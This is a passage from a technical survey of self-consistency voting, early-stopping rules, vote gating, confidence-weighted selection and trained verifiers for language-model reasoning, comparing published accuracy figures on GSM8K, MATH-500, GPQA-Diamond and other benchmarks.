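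### Replications with newer models

Newer models have less room to improve. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two Gemini 2.5 models with up to 20 samples. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which used about 15 times as many tokens. The smaller Flash-Lite improved until about 10 samples and became slightly less accurate after 15. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that combine several facts, it gained 0.4%.

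Loo tested Flash-Lite on only 250 questions, so a gain of 0.4 percentage points is one more correct answer. Loo also had a second model read all the solutions and choose the most consistent answer, instead of using a program to count the answers. The drop in accuracy after 15 samples may therefore come from the longer text that this model had to read.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran a larger replication with real vote counts. It used eight open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, five tests and eight samples per problem, for 74,944 samples in all. (Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each count as two models because Althoubi ran them with long reasoning on and off.) On MATH-500, voting raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the long-reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The long-reasoning models had fewer errors to fix, since they already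 solved about 95% of the problems with one sample, compared with 84% to 90% for the others. Voting removed almost exactly a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the other four tests, it removed 16% of the long-reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others'.

Voting still works on current models, with gains of a few points on MATH-500, compared with the 18 points PaLM gained on GSM8K in 2022. Althoubi also tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence signals, such as token probabilities and solution length. None was reliably better than plain counting across 280 combinations of method, model and test.

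### Agreement as a sign of confidence

The share of samples that agree with the most common answer can also be used as a measure of confidence. Wang and colleagues found that this share was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. A program could use it to decide which questions to pass on to a larger model or a person.

The reasoning is that a model's wrong answers vary, so it is unlikely to make the same mistake many times. Althoubi tested this by counting how often pairs of wrong answers to the same problem match. If five wrong samples contain one number three times and two other numbers once each, 3 of the 10 pairs match, or 30%. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the average match rate was 38% with long reasoning switched off and 51% with it on. The rate was higher with long reasoning in all ten comparisons, which included both open-ended and multiple-choice tests. Models using long reasoning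 are wrong less often, but when they are wrong, they repeat the same answer more, so agreement among their samples is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

On hard multiple-choice questions, agreement among samples can be weak evidence that an answer is correct. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. When at least three quarters of Qwen2.5-7B's samples agreed, their answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama-3-8B, it was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Llama's result is less surprising than Qwen's, because it scored 27.3% with one sample and guessing among four options scores 25%. Bahuguna has no explanation for why agreement failed. Having only four options may contribute, since Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond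 matched 65% of the time even without long reasoning, far more often than on MATH-500.

### Answers that a program can match

Voting requires recognizing when two answers are the same. For numbers, this mostly means cleaning up the text so that "$18" and "18.00" count together. Wang and colleagues took the first number after "The answer is". Multiple-choice letters are easier to compare. For computer code, researchers run each program on the same inputs and vote on the outputs. This kind of voting doesn't work for summaries or essays, because every sample is different.

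Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the samples into one prompt and asked the model itself to select the most consistent one. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) includes a version of the instruction, which asks for the most consistent response "based on majority consensus".

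With eight samples, universal self-consistency was nearly as accurate as ordinary voting. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 85.7% with greedy decoding, 90.4% with ordinary voting and 90.2% with universal self-consistency. On MATH, the scores were 30.8%, 37.9% and 37.4%. Universal self-consistency also worked on open-ended tasks, where ordinary voting could not. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 62.1% to 67.7%. The gain was small on one of two summarization tests and almost zero on the other.

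A model can pick the most common answer from only a limited number of samples. With 16 in the prompt, accuracy on GSM8K fell, which Chen, Aksitov and colleagues attribute to the long prompt and the model's imperfect counting. Small models may struggle with fewer samples. *Sample More, Reflect Less* reports a 17-point gap on MATH-500 that suggests this, although the model there had to name its best sample, not the most common answer. Where a program can match the answers, counting them that way takes less compute and is more reliable.

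Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, also report that universal self-consistency loses accuracy on short answers. Their method uses a few specially trained tokens to turn each response into a numerical summary of its meaning, then picks the response that agrees best with the others. It adds at most 0.9% to the running time and did better on average than ordinary voting and universal self-consistency across six short-answer and five long-answer tests.

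### Stopping early

A fixed N wastes samples on problems where the first few already agree. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed checking the count after every sample and stopping once the leader is safe. Suppose the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂. Their rule ignores all other answers and starts from the assumption that any split between these two is equally likely. Given the votes so far, the probability that the leader really is the more probable answer is

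∫₀^0.5 x^v₂ (1 − x)^v₁ dx, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1

where x stands for the runner-up's true share. Sampling stops when this probability passes 0.95, or after 40 samples.

For k identical answers in a row, the formula reduces to 1 − (1/2)^(k+1). Three identical answers give 0.938 and four give 0.969, so sampling stops after four. If one sample disagrees, the most common answer needs six votes before sampling stops. When ten samples are split 8, 1 and 1, the probability is 0.989 and sampling stops, but a split of 4, 4 and 2 gives 0.5 and sampling continues.

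Over 17 tests and three models, the rule used 3.3 times fewer samples on average than a fixed budget and lost less than 0.1% accuracy. The savings were smaller for the weakest model, Vicuna-13B, which needed 21.7 of the 40 samples per question, compared with 10.0 for GPT-3.5. When a model's answers vary more, it takes more samples for one answer to gain a clear lead. The savings also look larger because the fixed budget was 40. On the mathematics tests, the rule used 13.8 samples on average, more than the 5 or 10 that already bring most of the gain in accuracy.

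According to the survey in *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), some later variants stop sampling when the leading answer has stayed the same for a while, and others choose the number of samples from an estimate of the question's difficulty. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) try to match the vote that infinitely many samples would give, and use agreement to decide when a finite vote is close enough. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) has the model solve the problem once in words and once as a program, and can stop there if the two answers agree.

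A strict guarantee requires many more samples. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a stopping rule that keeps the risk of misidentifying the model's most likely answer below 5%, however often the program checks the count. Even if every sample agrees, this rule cannot stop before the 53rd, so it never stops early within the paper's budget of 20 samples. The four-sample rule can stop much sooner because it considers only two answers and doesn't correct for repeated checking.

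All these rules predict which answer will win the vote, but that answer may be wrong. Bahuguna tested a simple version on GPQA-Diamond. It drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise took a vote of 64. With this rule, Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.8% using about 40 samples per question, compared with 36.9% when it always used 64. The rule saved more than a third of the computation but could not identify the questions on which voting lowers accuracy.

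Testing whether voting helps on a new kind of problem therefore requires problems with known answers, and choosing N on those problems can make the chosen setting look better than it is. Li and Long compared 25 settings of gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K and kept the one with the best score. An ordinary 95% upper limit on that setting's error rate was too low in 22.5% of their trials, because the best score is usually due partly to luck. They derived a limit that remains valid after any amount of comparing, but it is loose. For a choice among 1, 3, 5 and 9 votes, the limit was 10.9%, while the measured error rate on fresh problems was 3.9%.

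## Voting among answers from small models

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that voting helped large models more than smaller ones. On their six arithmetic tests, UL2, with 20 billion parameters, gained 3 to 7 points, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, gained 9 to 24. In 2025, Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite on MATH-500. They compared a greedy answer with a vote over samples at temperature 0.7, using 4 to 256 samples in most experiments. The last column divides the gain by the share of problems that greedy decoding got wrong.

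| Model | Greedy | Voting | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 13.0 | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.4% | 58.4% | 17.0 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8% | 66.4% | 16.6 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 15.6 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.4% | 68.4% | 14.0 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.0% | 77.0% | 13.0 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 6.8 | 29% |
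| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.2% | 85.6% | 5.4 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.4% | 87.0% | 4.6 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 3.4 | 21% |

### Starting accuracy matters more than size

The two sets of results are consistent when the models are ordered by starting accuracy instead of size. The gain rises with starting accuracy, peaks somewhere in the middle and then falls. On GSM8K in 2022, it rose up to the two best models, which started near 60% and gained 17.9 points. In the 2025 results, models that started between 26% and 64% gained 13 to 17 points, but the gain fell to 6.8 points at 77% and 3.4 points at 84%. The 2022 models were all on the rising side, and the largest Qwen models are well into the decline.

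Voting picks a model's most common answer. It helps very weak models little because that answer is usually wrong, and it helps strong models little because they have few errors left to fix. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites work by Costello and colleagues in which voting added less to a single model as self-training raised its one-sample accuracy.

Starting accuracy does not fully explain the gains, though. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained 15.6 points on MATH-500 in the table above, but 1.5 points when Yang and colleagues tested it on 200 of the same problems.

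### Problems that voting fixes and problems it breaks

Yang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at 16 bits and at 4 bits per parameter, on the first 200 problems of GSM8K and of MATH-500. For every problem they generated one greedy answer and five samples, and they compared the greedy answer with the winner of the vote. The help rate is the share of problems where the greedy answer is wrong and the vote is right. The harm rate is the share where the greedy answer is right and the vote is wrong. On all other problems the two methods are both right or both wrong, so

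accuracy of voting = accuracy of greedy decoding + help rate − harm rate

| Model | Test | Greedy | Five votes | Help | Harm | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16-bit | GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% | +1.5 |
| Qwen, 4-bit | GSM8K | 20.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% | +4.0 |
| Gemma, 16-bit | GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% | +7.0 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | GSM8K | 15.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% | +2.5 |
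| Qwen, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% | +1.5 |
| Qwen, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% | −3.0 |
| Gemma, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% | +5.5 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | +2.0 |

In the first row, voting corrected 24 wrong answers on the 200 problems and made 21 correct answers wrong. The net gain was only 1.5 points, but voting changed the outcome on nearly a quarter of the problems.

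The one negative result is weak evidence that voting hurts. In that row, voting fixed 8 problems and broke 14, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time if fixing and breaking were equally likely. The two gains for 16-bit Gemma are the only ones in the table that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Over all eight rows, voting fixed 133 problems and broke 91, for an average gain of 2.6 points. Yang and colleagues ran each combination with only one random seed, so another run could change any row by a few problems.

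In 80% to 90% of the harmful cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. But the winner also had at most two votes on 47% of all problems for 16-bit Gemma and on 84% for 4-bit Qwen, so for Qwen the harmful cases were hardly different from the rest. In 42% to 67% of the harmful cases, the right answer was among the five samples but lost the vote.

With so few votes, the tie-breaking rule matters too. The five samples from 4-bit Qwen contained 4.2 different answers per problem on average, so all five must have differed on at least roughly a fifth of the problems. In those cases there was no most common answer, and the program picked the sample with the highest total log-probability, a quantity that gave poor results as a vote weight in 2022.

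### Deciding when to vote

If a program always made the right choice between the greedy answer and the vote, its accuracy would be the greedy accuracy plus the help rate, and it would beat voting by the harm rate. Yang and colleagues found that this ideal rule beat voting in all 12 of their comparisons, but it must do so whenever the harm rate is above zero.

A practical rule for when to vote, or gate, can't use the right answer. Their simplest gate averages the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens over the greedy answer, and votes if the gap is small. A second gate uses logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to predict when a vote will fix a wrong answer from 12 measurements, including the length of the greedy answer and the number of words and digits in the question. They set each gate to skip as many votes as possible while keeping 98% of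 the accuracy of always voting.

The next table pools the two tests and shows the gate that skipped the most votes for each model. The accuracies are calculated from the figures in the paper. Cost is the number of answers generated per question, which is 5 when the model always votes.

| Model | Votes skipped | Cost | Greedy | Gate | Always voting | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16-bit | 86.0% | 1.56 | 28.5% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 37.5% |
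| Qwen, 4-bit | 99.3% | 1.03 | 16.5% | 16.8% | 17.0% | 24.8% |
| Gemma, 16-bit | 44.7% | 3.21 | 30.0% | 35.8% | 36.3% | 40.0% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 57.9% | 2.68 | 12.5% | 14.5% | 14.8% | 18.5% |

The gate saves computation but does not avoid the harm. It is slightly less accurate than always voting and much less accurate than the perfect choice. The savings assume that the greedy answer counts as one of the five votes. If the program has to draw five new samples, the smallest saving falls from 36% to 25%.

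The accuracy figures are uncertain. Yang and colleagues chose the cutoff on the same problems they used to report the results, and the gate could keep as little as 76% to 86% of the voting accuracy, based on the lower ends of their confidence intervals. For 16-bit Qwen, four of the five measurements with the most weight were counts of commas, lines, words and characters in the question. Voting fixed twice as many problems on GSM8K as on MATH-500 for that model, so the gate may have partly learned to recognise which test a question came from. If so, it would work less well on a new kind of question.

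*Learning When to Sample* (2026) trains a similar gate on how confidence changes during the reasoning. With GPT-OSS 20B, the gate used 69% to 79% fewer tokens than self-consistency at similar accuracy. The savings were smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, whose confidence was noisier.

### When no answer has a majority

In *CCQA*, Kim and Yoon (2025) tested eight models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters on three arithmetic and three commonsense benchmarks. With five samples per question, plain voting beat a single chain of thought in 42 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark. It did worse in five, including Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 33.0% to 29.1%.

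On an average of 36% of the GSM8K problems, no answer got at least three of the five votes. The most common answer was wrong in about 81% of these cases. Kim and Yoon take this as a sign that voting on scattered answers is little better than choosing at random. But a model's samples usually scatter when the problem is hard for it, so a single sample would often be wrong too. The 81% error rate shows room for a better selection rule, but it doesn't show that voting made these answers worse.

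Their method keeps the vote when an answer has a majority. Otherwise it tries to work backwards from each solution to the question:

1. A small second model, Flan-T5, reads a solution and writes the question that it seems to answer.
2. A program compares this question with the original. The score is 0.4 times BLEU, which measures the overlap in wording, plus 0.6 times a measure of similarity in meaning.
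3. The method returns the answer whose rebuilt question has the highest score.

The idea is that a faulty solution often leaves out or changes something in the question. The greedy solution to the kennel problem, for example, never used the number of German Shepherds, so a question rebuilt from it would probably leave that number out. A solution that uses every number but combines them wrongly would be harder to catch. Another weakness is that the rebuilt question can include parts of the solution. In the paper's example about a woman who sells duck eggs, the rebuilt question says she has 9 eggs left to sell, which the original leaves the reader to work out.

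The gains over plain voting were small. The method scored higher in 36 of the 48 combinations, the same in seven and lower in five, with an average gain of 0.9 points. The largest gain, 5 points for Llama-3.2-3B on MultiArith, amounts to nine problems because that test has only 180. On the GSM8K problems without a majority, accuracy rose from 19.2% to 22.1%, which adds about one point over the whole test. The same table gives identical figures in two columns for SVAMP, another arithmetic test, which looks like a copying error. The extra model is small, but Kim and Yoon had to train it on questions and answers from three of the tests' training sets, because untrained models rebuilt the questions badly.

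Universal self-consistency, which asks the model to pick the most consistent answer, worked much worse than a plain vote at this size. Llama-3.2-3B scored 53.8% on GSM8K with this method and 69.3% with a plain vote. SmolLM2-360M copied the placeholder "Response X" from its instructions and continued with Response Y and Response Z.

### Why the measured gains differ so much

Yang and colleagues used only five samples, which alone could explain much of the difference. In the earlier example, where the right answer comes up 30% of the time and seven wrong answers come up 10% each, the right answer wins about 90% of the time with 40 votes but only 43% with five, if ties are broken at random. Five votes still beat a single sample, but most of the possible gain needs more.

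This example describes what Yang and colleagues saw in small models, whose answers scatter widely. They argue that more samples are not the obvious remedy, because the right answer was often among the samples and still lost the vote. But a right answer that loses by one vote among five samples can win among 40 if it is the model's most common answer. Yang and colleagues expect more samples to reduce the harm rate, though they did not test this.

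#### Repeated wrong answers

Voting fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. On the multiple-choice questions in GPQA-Diamond, Bahuguna found that going from one sample to 64 votes raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. But voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions, because the gains are larger than the losses. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, a large vote is almost never right, so accuracy on that question falls by about 20 points. If the model gives the right answer 45% of the time and no wrong answer comes close, a large vote raises accuracy by about 55 points. For Qwen, the largest loss on a question was 47 points and the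 largest gain was 66.

Small models' errors on arithmetic problems tend to be scattered, because a wrong number can be almost anything. When questions have plausible wrong options, like those in GPQA, many samples make the same mistake. Errors can also repeat in tasks with many steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) studied models that carry out a series of actions, where a wrong early action can lead every run to the same wrong answer. Voting over three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered.

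#### Rounding the weights

In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, rounding to 4 bits lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 27 points, for both greedy decoding and voting. It also made the sampled answers vary more, which makes a vote among five less reliable. For Gemma, the most common answer's average share of the votes fell from 58% to 48%. Voting improved accuracy less at 4 bits than at 16 bits in three of the four comparisons. The exception was Qwen on GSM8K, where voting gained 4.0 points at 4 bits and 1.5 at 16 bits. With only one run per combination, rounding is at most a partial explanation for the smaller gains.

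Rounding can also distort the signals that a gate uses. *BitCal-TTS* (2026) warns that a model rounded to 4 bits can look confident when its reasoning is unreliable, so a program that stops based on confidence may stop too early.

#### Answers that the program cannot read

Some of the gain from voting may come from getting a readable answer rather than from better reasoning. Suppose a model always solves a problem, but a program can read its final answer only 60% of the time. One sample then scores 60%. Five samples score 99% if the program drops the unreadable answers, because one readable answer is enough. Small models often fail to follow the requested format. Some of Llama-3.2-1B's solutions lacked the marker that Liu and colleagues used to find the final answer, so the researchers had a 32-billion-parameter model extract its answers instead.

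Kim and Yoon's results on StrategyQA, a test of yes-or-no questions, point to the same problem. Five yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, so for the 5.8% of questions without one, some samples must have given no answer that the program could read as yes or no. Rebuilding the question helped most on these questions, raising accuracy from 36.9% to 48.0%. Because there were so few of them, this raised accuracy on the whole test by about 0.6 points.

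Scores for the same model also vary between papers before any voting. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 39.0% on GSM8K with greedy decoding in Yang and colleagues' tests and 11.5% with a chain of thought in Kim and Yoon's. Voting raised Llama-3.2-3B from 49.8% to 69.3% in Kim and Yoon's tests, their largest gain on GSM8K, but *Constructing Reverse Thinking* reports 77.7% for a model of that name with one answer per problem. The prompt, the model version or the method of extracting answers could each explain the difference. Part of the 19.5-point gain from voting probably makes up for a poor baseline that a better prompt would also fix.

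### Choosing answers without a verifier

Several papers from 2026 try to improve on plain voting by using the probabilities that the model computes anyway. These methods need no second model, which would make them attractive on a phone. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, start from a measure of confidence at each token:

c = −(1/K) Σ log P(token j), summed over the K most probable tokens

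A model's confidence at each token can be measured by averaging the negative natural logs of the probabilities of the K most likely tokens. The result is high when one token takes nearly all the probability. With K = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8. Earlier methods average this value over each solution and keep the solution with the highest average. Kong and colleagues found that this works on easy problems but not on those a model solves in fewer than 20% of its attempts, where wrong solutions can score higher than correct ones.

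Their own score rewards solutions that start uncertain and end confident:

S = (average confidence near the end) − 3 × (average confidence near the start)

A solution whose confidence starts at 2.0 and ends at 8.0 scores 2.0, which is higher than the 1.5 for one that starts at 2.5 and ends at 9.0. The reasoning is that early uncertainty means the model has several approaches open, while early certainty can mean that it has settled on a wrong one. On the hard coding problems, a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 61% of the time. With average confidence, this happens about half the time, which is no better than chance.

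The only small model in Kong and colleagues' main comparison was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which they tested on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. One sample per problem solved 47.8% of them, and choosing among 64 samples with the best version of the new score solved 57.1%. Choosing the solution with the highest average confidence solved 54.9%, so most of the gain does not depend on the new idea. Choosing by the new score solved 54.0% when the window length was 20% of the text, the value they had fixed in advance.

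Coding suits this kind of method because software can't simply check whether two answers match. Where it can, voting is much more accurate than choosing a single solution. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B solved 76.5% with one sample, 80.7% with the best version of the new score and 92.7% with a plain vote. One reason, according to *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026), is that scattered errors cancel out in a vote but not when a rule picks the one highest-scoring solution. More samples also add more unusual solutions that could wrongly score highest.

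#### Weighted votes

A confidence score can also weight each vote, so that the errors still cancel. Kong and colleagues ranked the solutions by score and gave more weight to higher-ranked ones. For Qwen3-Next, a model of 80 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76.0% to as much as 82.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30. On GPQA-Diamond the gain was at most 0.6 points. With GPT-OSS-20B on the competition problems, some settings scored 6 points below the plain vote.

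Other results with small models are more favourable to weighted voting. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) weights each vote by how certain the model was over the last 500 tokens. This was the most accurate of four ways of counting votes in all nine tests with Qwen models or with Gemma 4-E4B, one of the two smallest Gemma 4 models. *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026) uses confidence in the opening part of a solution to drop weak attempts and uses the saved tokens for new ones. It reports better accuracy than other weighted votes with Qwen3-8B at equal token budgets. The smallest budget was 100,000 tokens per question, enough for about five full solutions, so the saving matters mostly to those who already have the compute for long answers. However, Althoubi's larger comparison found no weighting that was reliably better than plain counting.

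Some of these signals may reflect the length of a solution rather than the model's confidence in it. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined 8,000 solutions from a small long-reasoning model on two mathematics tests. Ranking the solutions by length worked at least as well as ranking them by any of the confidence scores, and one score did no better than chance after the researchers removed the effect of length.

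A signal can also separate easy questions from hard ones without showing which sample to trust on a given question. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports that confidence rises in correct solutions and falls in most incorrect ones, including those of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. But it compares all correct solutions on a test with all incorrect ones, and most of the correct ones probably come from easier questions.

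Bahuguna measured both kinds of separation for Qwen2.5-7B, using the model's confidence in its answer letter. Over the whole test, 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones were above a high confidence threshold. Within single questions, Bahuguna detected no difference in confidence between correct and incorrect samples. Even samples that disagreed with the majority typically favored their own answer over the next option by odds of at least 780 million to one. The model has apparently settled on an answer by the time it writes the letter, so the letter's probability does not show whether the reasoning was sound.

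#### Signals beyond token probabilities

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) takes one answer from each of several independently trained models instead of several samples from one model. The idea is that different models make different mistakes. But Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that combining models did much worse than voting among samples from one model. A phone using this method would also have to store every model.

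*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) weights votes with a signal that needs no token probabilities. The general idea is to cut a finished solution short, have the model complete it again and check whether it reaches the same answer. In experiments by Iwase and colleagues that Bahuguna describes, correct solutions led back to their own answer more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and test. Unlike the confidence in the final letter, this signal also helped separate correct from incorrect samples for the same question, ranking the correct one higher 54% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models were all long-reasoning models, and each repeated ending uses more tokens.

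## Verifiers that score finished solutions

A vote cannot recover a right answer that the model rarely gives, but a verifier can, because it scores each solution separately. If only one sample in a hundred is right but it gets the highest score, the program still returns the right answer.

A program can use a verifier's scores to choose among finished solutions, to guide the generator as it writes, or to prompt the generator to revise a low-scoring solution. Choosing is the simplest use because the generator produces samples as usual and the verifier only scores them afterward. The standard method is best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N samples.

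### Training a verifier on final answers

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on the roughly 7,500 practice problems in GSM8K:

1. Train the generator on the practice problems for 2 epochs.
2. Draw 100 solutions per practice problem from the generator, about 750,000 in all, and label each one correct or incorrect by its final answer.
3. Train a copy of the generator on the labelled solutions for one epoch, so that it outputs the probability that a solution is correct. This copy is the verifier.
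4. For each new problem, draw 100 solutions, score them all and return the one with the highest score.

An outcome verifier is trained on labels that depend only on final answers. These labels are easy to produce because nobody has to read the reasoning, but a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning also counts as correct. A process verifier scores each step instead.

The verifier predicts after every token whether the whole solution will turn out to be correct. The researchers also tried a verifier that makes one prediction at the end. It learned faster at first but soon started to overfit, improving on the practice problems but not on new ones. The researchers suspect that predicting throughout encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorizing final answers.

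With the full set of practice problems, the 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer after ordinary training. The verifier therefore improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. The two small models together need about a fifteenth of the large model's memory but more computation. If computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, generating 100 solutions with the small model takes about 3.4 times as much computation as generating one equally long solution with the large model, not counting the verifier.

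The verifier did not help when it was trained on few problems. The right answer is 147 for all 100 solutions to the kennel problem, so with so few problems a verifier can learn that answer without learning to judge the reasoning. The 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer training problems than the 6-billion-parameter ones to beat ordinary training.

Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suggest that a verifier may often rely on fairly crude clues rather than check a solution thoroughly, which would explain why a small one is enough.

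### Which model should be larger

In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) used much smaller models and reached the opposite conclusion about size. They had GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million school word problems with Python solutions, and used them to train generators with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They then trained verifiers on 48 programs for each GSM8K training problem. The 1.3-billion-parameter generator scored 68.2% on GSM8K with one answer and 81.5% when a verifier of the same size chose among 48 answers. GPT-3.5 scored 77.4%.

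The table shows GSM8K accuracy for every combination of sizes. Each column is a generator.

| Verifier | 125 million | 350 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one answer) | 63.1% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| 125 million | 68.9% | 68.8% | 71.7% |
| 350 million | 67.3% | 71.3% | 78.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 76.1% | 79.2% | 81.5% |

Starting from the smallest TinyGSM pair, a tenfold larger verifier adds 7.2 points and a tenfold larger generator adds 2.8. The two studies probably disagree about which matters more because different things limited their accuracy. The TinyGSM generators all trained on the same large set of problems, and the largest was only 5 points better than the smallest when each gave one answer. At least one of the largest generator's 32 samples was correct on 94% of problems, so most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong sample. In the 2021 study, the 175-billion-parameter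 generator was far better than the 6-billion-parameter one, so replacing the small generator helped a lot.

Training the verifier on a more varied set of programs, drawn from three stages of the generator's training instead of one, raised the final score from 78.9% to 81.5%. Liu and colleagues also examined the verifier's predictions token by token. Some matched human judgement, but those for one correct program looked strange even though the final verdict was right. The verifier may have learned patterns in this generator's programs that would not carry over to other generators.

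### When correct solutions are rare

A verifier's mistakes matter more when the generator is rarely right. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 20% of the time, 1,000 solutions include 200 correct ones and 800 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 180 of the correct ones and 80 of the wrong ones, so 69% of the solutions it accepts are correct. If the generator is right only 2% of the time, the verifier accepts 18 of the 20 correct solutions and 98 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 16% of the solutions it accepts are correct.

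In general, the share of accepted solutions that are right is

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

where p is the generator's accuracy, t is the share of right solutions that pass and f is the share of wrong solutions that pass. When p is small, f matters much more than t. At p = 2%, a verifier that passed every right solution would raise the share from 16% only to 17%, while cutting f from 10% to 1% would raise it to 65%.

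Real verifiers can be much worse than this example. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that a general language model used as a verifier on MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a specialized 7-billion-parameter verifier, accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The last two columns show the formula's results for these rates.

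| Verifier | Right solutions passed | Wrong solutions passed | Accepted solutions that are right, at p = 20% | At p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 10% | 69% | 16% |
| General language model | 83.8% | 33.6% | 38% | 5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 60.8% | 2.0% | 88% | 38% |

The strict verifier does best even though it rejects nearly two fifths of the correct solutions. It needs more samples, because at p = 2% the generator must write about 31 solutions for each one that passes. The 2.0% figure may make the verifier look better than it is, since the wrong solutions in that test were correct ones that researchers had deliberately corrupted.

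*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the generator's own accuracy. This is how much accuracy would rise if a program drew solutions until the verifier accepted one, with no limit on attempts. In the worked example, the gain is 49 points at p = 20% and 14 points at p = 2%. Across 144 pairs of generator and verifier, the measure predicted the real gain better with ten attempts than with three. Gains were largest when the two models came from different families and smallest when a model checked its own solutions. Mathematical and logical tasks benefited more than factual ones.

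### Why more samples can lower accuracy

Best-of-N returns the solution with the highest score, so it succeeds only if a correct solution outscores every wrong one. Each new sample could become the top-scoring solution, whether it is right or wrong. In the 2021 experiments, the 6-billion-parameter system improved as the number of samples rose to 400 and then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They used 100 samples in most of their tests because this gave most of the benefit with modest computation.

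Later papers call this reward hacking, because researchers often call a verifier a reward model. It happens here without any training. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain it by comparing the highest scores of right and wrong solutions. Suppose the scores of each kind follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the scores are spread. The highest of N scores is then roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N). If right solutions have the higher mean but wrong solutions have the wider spread, the best wrong score starts lower but rises faster. The two draw level at about

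N* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

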